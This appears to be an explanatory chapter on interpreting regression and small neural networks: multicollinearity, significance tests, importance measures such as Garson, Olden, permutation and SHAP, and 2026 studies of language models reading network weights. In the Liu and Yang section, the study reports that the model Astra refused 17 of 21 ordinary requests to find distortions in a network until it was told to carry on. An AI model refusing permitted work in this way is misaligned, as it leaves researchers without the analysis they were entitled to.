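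In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem mainly in two physics datasets. In one, 81 properties of a material's chemical elements are used to predict the temperature below which it becomes a superconductor. With 810 training materials the predictions were good, but the coefficients varied so much between resampled datasets that their standard deviations were often as large as their averages. One input with one of the largest coefficients had a variance inflation factor of around 10,000, so its standard error was about 100 times as large as it would be if the input were uncorrelated with the others.

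With 16,200 materials the coefficients became stable, but many pairs of similar inputs still had coefficients with opposite signs. For example, the arithmetic and geometric means of the atomic masses in a material are almost the same number, yet their coefficients had opposite signs. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a failure of physical interpretation. The coefficients may still correctly describe the effect of raising one mean while holding the other fixed, though few people would ask about that effect. Such a change alters the spread of the masses, so the two coefficients partly describe the effect of that spread.

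Ridge regression, which is least squares with a weight penalty, removed most of the variation and most of the sign changes without making the predictions less accurate. But the coefficients can change a lot with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays almost the same. An analyst who chooses the penalty by accuracy alone may therefore get coefficients that a slightly different penalty would have changed.

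Economic data can have the same problem. The dividend-price and earnings-price ratios, for example, both have the share price in the denominator. Networks have it too, because the output layer is a regression on hidden units that are often correlated. In the marker network, the correlation between h1 and h2 is 0.82 if the four combinations of yes-or-no markers are equally common.

### Inference about the function

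Analysts can still calculate standard errors and run significance tests for properties that all equivalent versions of a network share, such as its predictions, its average slopes, or whether an input matters.

In 1989, Halbert White derived how trained weights vary from sample to sample when the sample is large. His theory treats the network as a nonlinear regression of fixed size and describes the variation around one solution. It still applies when reordering hidden units or flipping their signs produces millions of equivalent solutions, because these are separate and each has the same shape around it. It doesn't apply when the network has redundant units, because a continuum of weights then fits equally well.

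McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, use this type of theory to test each input. An input such as age has one weight into each hidden unit. The null hypothesis is that all of these weights are zero, in which case age would have no effect on the prediction. Weights of zero stay zero when the hidden units are reordered, rescaled or have their signs flipped, so the hypothesis means the same thing in every equivalent version of the network.

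A network with two hidden units predicted the annual medical bills of 1,338 insured Americans with a typical error of $4,634, compared with $6,107 for a linear regression. Body mass index had weights of 0.02 and 3.49 into the two units. These weights mean little on their own, but a joint test of them gave a p-value below 0.001.

McInerney and Burke measure an input's effect by raising it by a set amount for each person in the data and averaging the change in the prediction. Smoking raised the average predicted bill by $23,850, and the linear regression's coefficient was almost identical. But the regression added $339 per point of BMI at every level, while in the network BMI had an effect only between about 20 and 35. Smoking also raised the network's predicted bills more for people with a high BMI, an interaction that the regression left out.

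The test depends on the network having the right size. McInerney and Burke simulated data from networks with six inputs and known weights, and ran the test on 1,000 datasets for each setting. An irrelevant input should appear significant 5% of the time. With three relevant inputs, the rate was between 3.5% and 5.5% for two or four hidden units, but for six hidden units it was 49% with 500 observations and still 30% with 2,000.

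They recommend a small weight penalty and a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. The failing case had six inputs and six hidden units, so it met that size limit. Limiting the hidden units to the number of inputs that matter would be safer, but an analyst who already knew that number would have little need for the test.

*Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) tests an input using the slopes of the network's predictions rather than its weights. The test statistic is the squared slope of the prediction with respect to that input, averaged over the records. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. In the marker network with graded values, the slope for the first marker is 0, 1 or 3, depending on the strip. With one patient in each strip, the statistic would be (0 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.3, regardless of how the hidden units are ordered or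 scaled. For a linear regression, the statistic is the squared coefficient.

The theory behind the network test assumes independent observations, continuous inputs, a smooth true relation and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose number grows slowly with the sample size. Horel and Giesecke ran a simulation with 100,000 observations in which seven of eight inputs affected the outcome, six of them through curves or interactions. The network test detected all seven in each of 250 datasets, while a standard test in a linear regression reliably detected only the input with a straight-line effect. But when they computed the network test's threshold one way, the irrelevant input was significant in 35% of the datasets instead of the intended 5%. When they approximated the same threshold another way, the rate was zero.

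They then applied the test to 76,247 house sales in a Californian county and found all but four of the 68 inputs significant. With so many records, even a tiny effect passes the test, so significance is a poor guide to its size. The next section explains how to rank inputs by effect size.

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, deal with deep ReLU networks. They prove a bound on the distance between the fitted function and the true one, without any statement about the weights. With n observations and d continuous inputs, and a true function with β bounded derivatives, the average squared distance is, with high probability, at most a constant times:

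n^(−β/(β+d)) · (log n)^8 + (log log n)/n

An analyst can then use the network as a first step in estimating a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment, with a valid confidence interval. This works if the squared distance shrinks faster than 1/√n, which by the formula requires β to exceed d. With seven continuous inputs, the true function would need at least eight bounded derivatives, and nobody can check that in hospital data. Farrell and colleagues' application, to catalogue mailings, had about 150 inputs. Inputs with only a few possible values don't count towards d, but the remaining ones could easily make the condition implausible.

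The theorem also assumes independent observations and a bounded outcome, so it does not cover a series of monthly inflation figures. An analyst estimating a treatment effect still needs the causal assumptions that any regression would need.

These methods measure uncertainty from the sample and assume that training finds the best fit or comes close to it. McInerney and Burke start each simulated network from ten random sets of weights to make this more likely. Miller and Blume's results suggest that an ordinary training run can end some distance from the best fit, so a confidence interval computed from one trained network may be too narrow.

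## Measures of how much each input matters

A significance test can show that a network depends on age, but not whether age matters more than blood pressure. Importance measures are meant to allow such comparisons by giving each input one number. The marker network is a useful test of these measures because its behaviour is known. When neither marker is present, adding either one raises the log-odds by 1, and adding the other then raises them by 3. A single number per marker can't represent both effects, so a measure has to average them, use only one, or leave both out.

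### Measures computed from the weights

Garson proposed an early measure in 1991 for networks with one hidden layer. Each input gets a share of each hidden unit, equal to its absolute weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights into that unit. The shares are then averaged over the units, with the absolute output weights deciding how much each unit counts:

importance of input i = (|v_1|·s_1i + … + |v_K|·s_Ki) / (|v_1| + … + |v_K|)

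Here s_ki is input i's share of unit k. In the marker network, each marker has a 0.5 share of each unit, so each gets (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 50%. Deleting the second unit removes the interaction between the markers, but each still gets 50%.

Garson's formula takes absolute values, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, which extends the formula to two hidden layers, warns its medical readers about this.

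In ReLU networks, the shares also depend on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units, which is a less familiar fault. For example, a network that computes log-odds = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) gives each input a 50% share. Rewriting the second term as 10·ReLU(0.1·x2) changes no prediction, but the shares become 9% and 91%. Published versions of the formula also differ. In *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), the output weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a unit that barely affects the output counts as much as any other.

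Olden's measure, the sum from the previous section, multiplies each weight from an input into a hidden unit by that unit's output weight and adds the products, keeping their signs. It is 3 for each marker, which equals the marker's effect only when the other marker is present. The sum ignores bias terms and activation functions, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, so it treats every unit as always switched on.

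Although the sum survives rescaling, rewriting the network in another way can change it. Take the second formula for the marker network from the section on hidden layers, which gives patients the same risks:

log-odds = −2 + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Olden's sum for each marker is now 1 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 4. No patient has an effect of 4, because the two units are never on together. The sum can also be zero for an input that matters. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, but its weight products, 1 and −1, cancel. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a widely used program, advises against comparing Olden's values between models.

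The main evidence for Olden's measure is a simulation. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated data in which they knew the true importance of every input, trained networks on them, and compared each measure's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for Olden's measure and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's measure did worst, although it was the one ecologists used most. The result is good evidence against Garson's measure, but it shows less about networks with strong interactions, where an input has no single true importance.

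Both measures assume that large weights mark the important parts of a network. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tested this for hidden units in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They switched off many combinations of units to measure how much each unit contributed to accuracy, then compared that contribution with the average size of the unit's weights. Without a weight penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks with up to about 50 hidden units, roughly the number the task needed. The correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, it was high at every network size.

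A penalised weight tends to stay large only if it reduces the error, so weight size is a better guide to how much an input matters in a penalised network than in an unpenalised one. However, the experiment covered images and hidden units, not clinical inputs.

### Slopes of the log-odds

The generalized weight of an input is the slope of the log-odds with respect to that input, calculated separately for each patient. In a logistic regression it equals the input's coefficient, and in the marker network it is the slope in the patient's strip (0, 1 or 3).

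Slopes describe small changes, so they suit yes-or-no inputs poorly. A patient with exactly one marker is at the threshold where the second unit switches on. Most software sets ReLU's slope there to zero, so the generalized weight of the missing marker is 1, although acquiring it would add 3.

Zhang (2016), in *Neural networks*, a tutorial for doctors, interprets a wide spread of an input's generalized weights across patients as a sign that its effect does not follow a straight line, but an interaction can produce the same spread, as in the marker network.

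Günther and Fritsch (2010), in *neuralnet*, trained a network with two hidden units on data from 248 women, a third of them infertile. The inputs were age and the numbers of births, induced abortions and miscarriages. For a woman of 42 with one birth and one induced abortion, the slope was 4.28 per miscarriage and 0.15 per year of age. The slope for age was close to zero for all the women, so they concluded that age has no effect.

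They also printed the trained weights, so we can work out the other measures. Garson's formula gives age a share of 31% and miscarriages 30%. Nearly all of age's share comes from its largest weight, 2.9, into the second hidden unit. That unit has an S-shaped activation function, and its weighted sum is already about 60 by the age of 20. Its output is therefore 1 for every woman, so the weight only adds a constant.

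But age does affect the prediction, because its slope is per year and adds up over larger age differences. Changing the 42-year-old's age to 32 in the formula, with her other inputs unchanged, lowers her predicted probability of infertility from 62% to 32%.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

To compute an input's permutation importance, the analyst measures the network's loss on test records, shuffles that input's values among the patients, and measures the loss again without retraining. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defines the importance as the increase in loss, averaged over many random shuffles.

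If the four combinations of markers are equally common and the marker network's risks are correct, its average cross-entropy is 0.376. Shuffling either marker raises it to 0.614, so each marker has an importance of 0.238. Like Garson's shares, these values are the same for both markers and don't reveal the interaction, but they do depend on what the network predicts. Any two networks that make the same predictions, including on the combinations that shuffling creates, get the same values.

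Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The analyst sets the input to a chosen value for every patient, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions. If all combinations of markers are equally common, the average log-odds are −2.5 when nobody has the first marker and −0.5 when everybody does, a difference of 2.

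This is the average of the effects 1 and 3, and it depends on how many patients in the data have the second marker. If only one patient in ten had it, the difference would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Plotting a separate curve for each patient, instead of the average, would show both effects.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used them in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the inputs, and the sum to divide is the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and notes how much each switch changes the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

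The log-odds are −3 for the baseline patient, who has neither marker, and 1 for a patient with both, so the difference to divide between the markers is 4.

| Order | Credit to marker 1 | Credit to marker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker 1, then marker 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Marker 2, then marker 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions Dixit and colleagues list. The credits add up to the whole difference. Players that contribute equally to every group get equal credit, and a player that never contributes gets none. If two games are added together, each player's credits are added too.

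SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, can show how much each input raised or lowered one patient's prediction relative to a baseline, usually the average prediction over a set of records. To evaluate a combination of inputs, it draws values for the remaining inputs from those records. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, but 130 economic series have far too many to evaluate, so software samples them. A later section applies Shapley values to inflation forecasts.

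Credits of 2 and 2 do not show that the markers interact. A network with log-odds = −3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 would produce the same credits. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measures the interaction directly from four predictions. For the two markers it is:

log-odds with both − log-odds with only the first − log-odds with only the second + log-odds with neither = 1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 2

The result is zero whenever the effects are additive. Slopes can't replace this measure, because inside each strip of a ReLU network the slope for one marker doesn't change with the value of the other.

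Di Cecco also trained networks to predict Californian house prices, adding the square of this difference to the loss as a penalty. A light penalty removed 91% of the interaction but raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Much of the interaction that such measures detect in a trained network may therefore contribute little to its accuracy.

### The choice of baseline

For a patient with both markers, the credits for the first and second markers depend on the comparison, and the following three pairs are all correct. The credits are 2 and 2 against a patient with neither marker, 1.25 and 1.25 against the average log-odds of the four equally common marker combinations (−1.5), and 0 and 3 against a patient with only the first marker.

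The choice of baseline can change whether an input appears to raise or lower a prediction. In *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, Oh (2025) trained a network on house prices in the Boston area. One input was the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status", which was 7.53% for one house. SHAP gave this input a contribution of +$2,140 to the predicted price, while Oh's method, which measures contributions from zero, gave it −$8,560.

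The SHAP baseline is the average prediction, about $23,200, and this house has a more favorable value for this input than a typical house. Compared with a baseline of zero percent, however, its 7.53% lowers the prediction. Shuffling this input raised the typical error by about $3,000, more than shuffling any other input did. Readers could form quite different ideas about this input depending on which of the three figures they saw.

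### Correlated inputs

Suppose the two markers always occur together, and half the patients have both. The marker network and a network with log-odds = −3 + 4·x1 then make the same predictions for every patient in this population. Permutation importance is 0.26 for each marker in the marker network, but 0.68 for the first marker and 0 for the second in the other network. If we removed the first marker and retrained, we would lose no accuracy, since the second carries the same information.

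If two markers always occur together, shuffling one of them also creates patients with only one marker, whom nobody has observed. Permutation importance then depends on how the network behaves where it had no data. In a simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), five inputs had equal effects, but two of them had a correlation of 0.9. With both neural networks and random forests, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three, and often above another input with a larger true effect. Linear regressions ranked the inputs correctly, since they follow the same straight line beyond the data.

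One remedy is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) compares this method with ordinary shuffling on British health records. For networks that predicted people's age, the conditional method rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling had marked as important. But it measures only what an input adds to the others, so if two scans contain the same information, both can have an importance near zero even though the network relies on them.

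SHAP has the same problem when it draws replacement values without considering the patient's other inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order. Their proof, which they checked by computer, is that if two equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that reflects each model must change between them.

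Put this way, the theorem is close to a restatement of the Rashomon effect, and a faithful measure should change when the model does. How often rankings change in practice is more informative. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks from different seeds on breast cancer data with 30 inputs. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 87% swapped places in the SHAP rankings of more than a tenth of the networks. When SHAP was recomputed for a single network with different random samples, only 11% swapped that often, so the networks themselves differed.

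The 87% includes pairs of inputs that hardly matter, so their order is of little interest. But the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which are almost the same measurement, swapped places in the ranking 40% of the time. In Lending Club loan data, where correlated inputs had clearly different importance, boosted trees always ranked them in the same order. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear.

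### What an attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP, that treat each input separately when inputs don't interact. The credits these methods assign add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. Suppose a model predicts risk from body temperature alone, and the risk is lowest near 37 °C. A patient at 34 °C and another at 40 °C have the same high predicted risk. Temperature is the only input, so it gets all the credit, and the same amount for both patients. Yet a higher temperature would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

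Their theorem generalises this example. If the inputs are continuous and the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, any credit can occur with any behaviour of the prediction near the patient. Someone who knows only the credit therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether a higher value of the input would raise the prediction.

This result is a worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and checked whether SHAP values indicated which way a prediction would move when an input changed. The SHAP values were about as accurate as guessing. On simple tabular data, the slope of the network's output with respect to the input could do better.

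### Measures that disagree

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) uses two methods to rank the predictors of hospital admission among older patients with several long-term conditions. In a penalised linear regression, SHAP ranked age first by a wide margin. The top predictors by permutation importance were prescriptions such as blood thinners and vitamin D, along with being housebound and having no recorded ethnicity.

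Part of the reason may be that the two measures add up effects differently. In a linear model, permutation importance based on squared error grows with the square of an input's coefficient, whereas the average absolute SHAP value grows in proportion to the coefficient. Suppose that a drug taken by 1% of patients adds 1 to the prediction, and that age typically moves it by 0.08. Permutation importance is then 0.020 for the drug and 0.013 for age, but the average absolute SHAP value is 0.020 for the drug and about 0.064 for age. Compared with SHAP, permutation importance therefore favours large effects on a few patients over small effects on everybody.

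The defence of these measures is that they disagree because they answer different questions. For the first marker, with equally common combinations, the answers are:

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the absolute weights belongs to this marker? | Garson | 50% |
| How steep would the log-odds be if both units were always on? | Olden | 3 |
| How steep are the log-odds for this patient? | Generalized weight | 0, 1 or 3 |
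| How much worse are the predictions if we scramble the marker? | Permutation importance | 0.238 |
| How much do the average log-odds rise if everyone has the marker? | Partial dependence | 2 |
| How much of the gap between a patient with both markers and one with neither do we credit to it? | Shapley value | 2 |
| How far do the log-odds fall if a patient with both markers loses this one? | Change the input and recalculate | 3 |

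Few people have any reason to ask the question in the first row. The other questions can all be useful if the analyst chooses one before choosing a measure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which studies contributions to a shared fund, uses permutation importance to measure how much out-of-sample accuracy falls when an input is shuffled, and SHAP to measure the size and direction of an input's effect on a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the approach in the last row. Once the question is precise, the simplest method is often to run the model on the changed inputs.

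### What the network uses and what affects the outcome

Every row of the table describes the network's predictions, so a high importance for the breathing tube would not be a reason to stop using tubes, just as a large regression coefficient would not be. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026), which found that symptoms before sinus surgery mattered most to its network's predictions, states that permutation importance reflects "predictive dependence and not causal effects".

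An input can also have a large effect on the outcome but an importance of zero, if the network gets the same information from another input. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case from cancer medicine. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by how much accuracy improves when they add genetic data to clinical variables. But genes may act partly through the state of the disease, which the clinical variables already describe, so a small improvement doesn't mean that genes matter little.

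Asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which each cause is added before its effects. If genes affect an outcome by causing a disease, the genes then get credit for that effect. The analyst has to know which inputs cause which, because the trained network can't show this.

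## Reading a small clinical network from its weights

The full list of a neural network's weights, put into its formula, determines every prediction the network can make. Individual weights are nearly unreadable, because a network has millions of equivalent versions and even a large weight can have no effect on any patient's prediction. Reading a network therefore means calculating with all of its weights together, and in November 2026 several groups tested whether a large language model could do this.

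### The claim and its critics

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) printed the weights of small networks as text and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. One network, with 17,253 weights, played the video game Breakout. Astra named the game without running any code, and did the same for three other game networks. It also raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Takehi and colleagues called this weight-space programming and judged it "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms".

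Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that these results came from different techniques. Astra worked from the printed weights without code or any way to run the network in only three of the experiments, and those networks had at most 172,000 weights. To fix Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, added that the evidence that Astra could name a network's task without tools consisted of seven correct answers, for four games and three shapes.

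The game networks were also unusually easy to read. Each input stood for one cell of a grid and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to plot the size of the weights leaving each cell. The plot for Breakout shows a band along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the game test three times with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Both named the game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights and not guessing from the prompt. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the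 game worked. In a game about hitting moles, for instance, it mistook the action that hits a mole for one the player avoids.

A reader can name a game correctly and still miss most of what the network does, so naming the game is a weak test. Two clinical studies from the same month used a stricter test, in which researchers planted a known relationship or flaw in each network and checked whether the language model found it.

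### Planted relationships in simulated patients

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated groups of 20,000 adults with bleeding around the brain from a burst blood vessel. The outcome was death within a month. Ten inputs were clinical, such as age, sex, high blood pressure and whether the patient was a farmer. Ten more were invented laboratory values, l1 to l10, each between 0 and 10, so that medical knowledge would be no help in guessing their effects. The log-odds of death had a clinical part and at most one of these planted terms:

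threshold: 0.9 · max(l3 − 6, 0)

interaction: 1.6 · s(l5) · s(l8), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The threshold term is zero up to a value of 6 and then rises by 0.9 per unit. The interaction adds about 1.6 when both values are high and almost nothing otherwise. Some cohorts had neither effect, to check for false alarms.

Liu and Yang trained networks of tanh units on these patients, and asked Astra to explain each one and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. They counted a planted relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half its strength in the network. Astra worked under one of three conditions: with the weights in the prompt and no tools, with a calculator that ran code on the weights, or with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. The table shows how often it recovered the relationship. (The smallest networks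 had 11 inputs and planted relationships of their own.)

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator, weights | Calculator, predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 6 of 6 | – | – |
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The counts overstate how well reading without tools worked, because the rule for counting a recovery is lenient. On the networks with 3,457 weights, three estimates of the interaction ranged from zero to 2.39 times its strength in the network. One prediction from such a network takes more than 3,000 multiplications, and tracing a curve takes many predictions. Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the slopes for one mid-range patient, aged 60 with every laboratory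 value at 5, and extended them in straight lines.

The slopes were correct, but they are a poor way to measure an interaction. In the planted formula, the slope for l5 at that patient is 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Extending that slope from l5 = 2 to l5 = 8 gives a predicted rise of 2.4 in the log-odds, whatever the value of l8. The true rise is close to zero when l8 is low and about 1.6 when l8 is high. Adding the straight lines for l5 and l8 gives an interaction of zero.

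On small networks, Astra seems to have worked out the function rather than recognised a familiar pattern in the weights. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the sign of half of them, which changes the list of weights but not the predictions. Astra's formulas hardly changed. In them, the planted relationships had strengths of 2.35 and 1.72 before and 2.44 and 1.71 after.

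When the models had a calculator, network size no longer mattered. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, with strengths between 0.85 and 1.11 times the network's own, and never reported one in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Three other GPT-6 models did about as well on the networks they were given. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. The previous section's measure of an interaction uses only four predictions, here with l5 and l8 each set to 2 or 8, so it can be computed without looking inside the network. Most of the questions in that section's table can also be answered that way.

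These were smooth functions of 20 inputs, and the planted terms were simple. A function with thousands of inputs, or with an abrupt change in a region nobody thinks to test, would be harder to map from predictions alone. Liu and Yang's result is about networks of the size hospitals use for tables of patient data.

### Women farmers whose deaths went unrecorded

In a second experiment, Liu and Yang added an error to the records. In some places families take dying patients home, and the hospital never records the death. They imitated this by lowering the log-odds of a recorded death by 3.0 for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. A woman with a true risk of 50% would then have a 4.7% chance of a recorded death. The network, which had 209 weights, learned about half of this error. Its log-odds for these women were 1.60 lower than those of a network trained on correct records, which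 would turn a risk of 50% into 17%.

Liu and Yang asked Astra to find groups whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied. With a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair such distortions. It argued, for example, that what a patient's other characteristics "imply" is undefined without a reference. Liu and Yang accept the mathematics but say it addresses a different question. When they added a paragraph telling Astra to choose a defensible reference and carry on, it declined none of 24 requests.

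Astra then used the calculator to fit an additive model (one with no interactions) to the network's predictions for artificial patients, and looked for groups whose predictions departed from it. It found the women farmers in all six runs, including three without access to the weights, and put the age boundary almost exactly at 65. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs, both times putting the boundary at 70. On the network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm in six runs with the calculator.

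A script without any language model found the group in under a second, using only predictions. It fitted the same kind of additive model, tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions with an optional age limit, and also put the boundary at 70. Another script, based on a decision tree, failed. Liu and Yang wrote the successful script knowing what kind of group they had hidden, which an auditor would not know. Astra designed its own search, which is the better reason to use it.

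The additive reference also limits what such an audit can find. If the hospital had under-recorded deaths among all farmers, the error would have become part of the effect of farming, leaving no departure from additivity for Astra or a script to detect.

Correcting the network is the one task that requires the weights, but it was harder than finding the fault. In three runs, Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the log-odds of the women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged. A tanh network's output changes smoothly with age, so it can't make an exact jump at 65. Astra therefore minimised the largest error for any patient by adding 0.8 to everybody. When given a tolerance and a calculator, it raised the group by about 1.5 and shifted other patients by 0.2 on average. A short script that turned one hidden unit into a switch for the group achieved the same rise and shifted the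 others by 0.13.

### Ignored inputs and shifted thresholds

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied networks that screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Eight numbers describe each request, including the intended tumour dose and the spinal cord limit. Under a written protocol, a request goes to a physicist if any of four rules applies, for example if the cord limit is lower than the lowest dose achievable for that patient. Other requests go straight to automated planning. The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and 433 parameters, and the largest had 4,801.

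Nusrat and Nusrat introduced the flaws through the training data. To silence a rule, they made sure another rule applied whenever it did, so a network could decide every training request correctly without learning the silenced rule. In three other networks, they shifted the cord rule so that it applied only when the limit was more than 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) too low. Claude Opus 5.5 then received the protocol and the weights, but no tools or data. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with a silenced rule or a shifted threshold. It mostly missed flaws confined to a narrow range of inputs.

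A silenced rule is visible in the first layer because of the way training moves the weights. As in the worked training step for the marker network, the gradient for the weight from input i into hidden unit k is an average over the training records:

gradient = average of (error × effect of unit k on the output × x_i)

If an input is zero in every record, this is exactly zero and the weight stays near its small starting value. That is also why the game networks produced pictures, as Goworek and colleagues explain. The inputs of a silenced rule do vary. But once the network decides the requests correctly by means of the other rule, the errors are close to zero whatever those inputs are, so little pushes their weights up. Any weight penalty pulls them down. A simple measure of what is left is the size of all the weights leaving an input:

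size of input i = √(w_1i² + w_2i² + … + w_Ki²)

Nusrat and Nusrat computed this for each rule's own inputs and picked the rule with the smallest average. The method used no language model and identified the silenced rule in all 20 networks that had one.

An input cannot affect any prediction if all its first-layer weights are zero, but a large weight doesn't guarantee an effect, as age's largest weight in the infertility network showed.

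The sizes were no help with the shifted cord rule, because those networks used the right inputs and only the starting point was wrong. For a ReLU unit with a single input, the output is ReLU(w·x + b). With a positive w, it becomes positive when w·x + b = 0, at x = −b/w. A cord unit has a weight of about w on the lowest achievable dose and about −w on the limit, so it responds to the shortfall between them. Because the network receives doses in units of 10 gray, the unit switches on at:

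shortfall in gray = −10·b/w

A unit with w = 4 and b = −1, for example, switches on at 2.5 gray. In the three flawed networks, the earliest cord unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray. In all the other networks with such a unit, it switched on at 0.03 gray or less. Rescaling makes a ReLU unit's individual weights arbitrary, but it multiplies w and b by the same positive number, so their ratio and the switch-on point don't change. Claude's answers used the same calculation.

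This works because the cord unit responds mainly to one quantity. In a unit that mixes many inputs, the switch-on point for each depends on the values of the others, so no single ratio describes it. Nusrat and Nusrat stress that each silenced rule and shifted threshold was visible in single units, and that they chose their two statistics knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

Claude's diagnoses depended on the weights. Given only the protocol, it guessed in all three attempts that the jaw rule was the most likely to fail, and predicted the opposite of the planted error. But testing the networks' decisions was faster than reading their weights. Checking all 21 networks in the main experiment against the protocol on 399,528 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. When Claude could try up to 150 requests without seeing the weights, it found the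 silenced rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes, on one network of each kind.

### Repairs, and networks with nothing wrong

Claude repaired all 16 networks whose flaw it had named, changing a median of three of the 433 parameters. To correct the shifted threshold, it changed only the bias terms of one to three units, which moved the points at which they switch on. In 14 of the 16 repairs, no correct decision became wrong. Ordinary retraining on requests labelled by the protocol also repaired every network, in about three seconds, but changed nearly all the parameters. A physicist can check three numbers by hand, which is an advantage for a model already in clinical use.

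Some of Claude's repairs used weights as large as 20 million, and every repair with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use for speed. In most of these cases the score overflowed and every request went to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have seen.

Claude found it harder to confirm that a network was sound than to find a fault. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two unprompted and a third only after Nusrat and Nusrat demanded an answer, calling that reading tentative. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. The interface's safety filter interrupted most of these audits, so the results may understate what the model can do. But clearing a network is also a different kind of task, because it requires ruling out errors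 across all the combinations of switched-on units that a request can produce, whereas one weak set of weights is enough to expose a silenced rule.

Finding one flaw does not show that a network has no others. Four early networks had a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude correctly reported the planted flaw in all four networks but missed this one.

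### The function, noise included

Liu and Yang's networks without a planted relationship still had small bends. With the calculator, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run on these networks, typically a change of 0.3 to 0.5 in the log-odds across the range of a laboratory value. It described the relationships and their sizes correctly for the networks, but the simulated patients had no such relationships.

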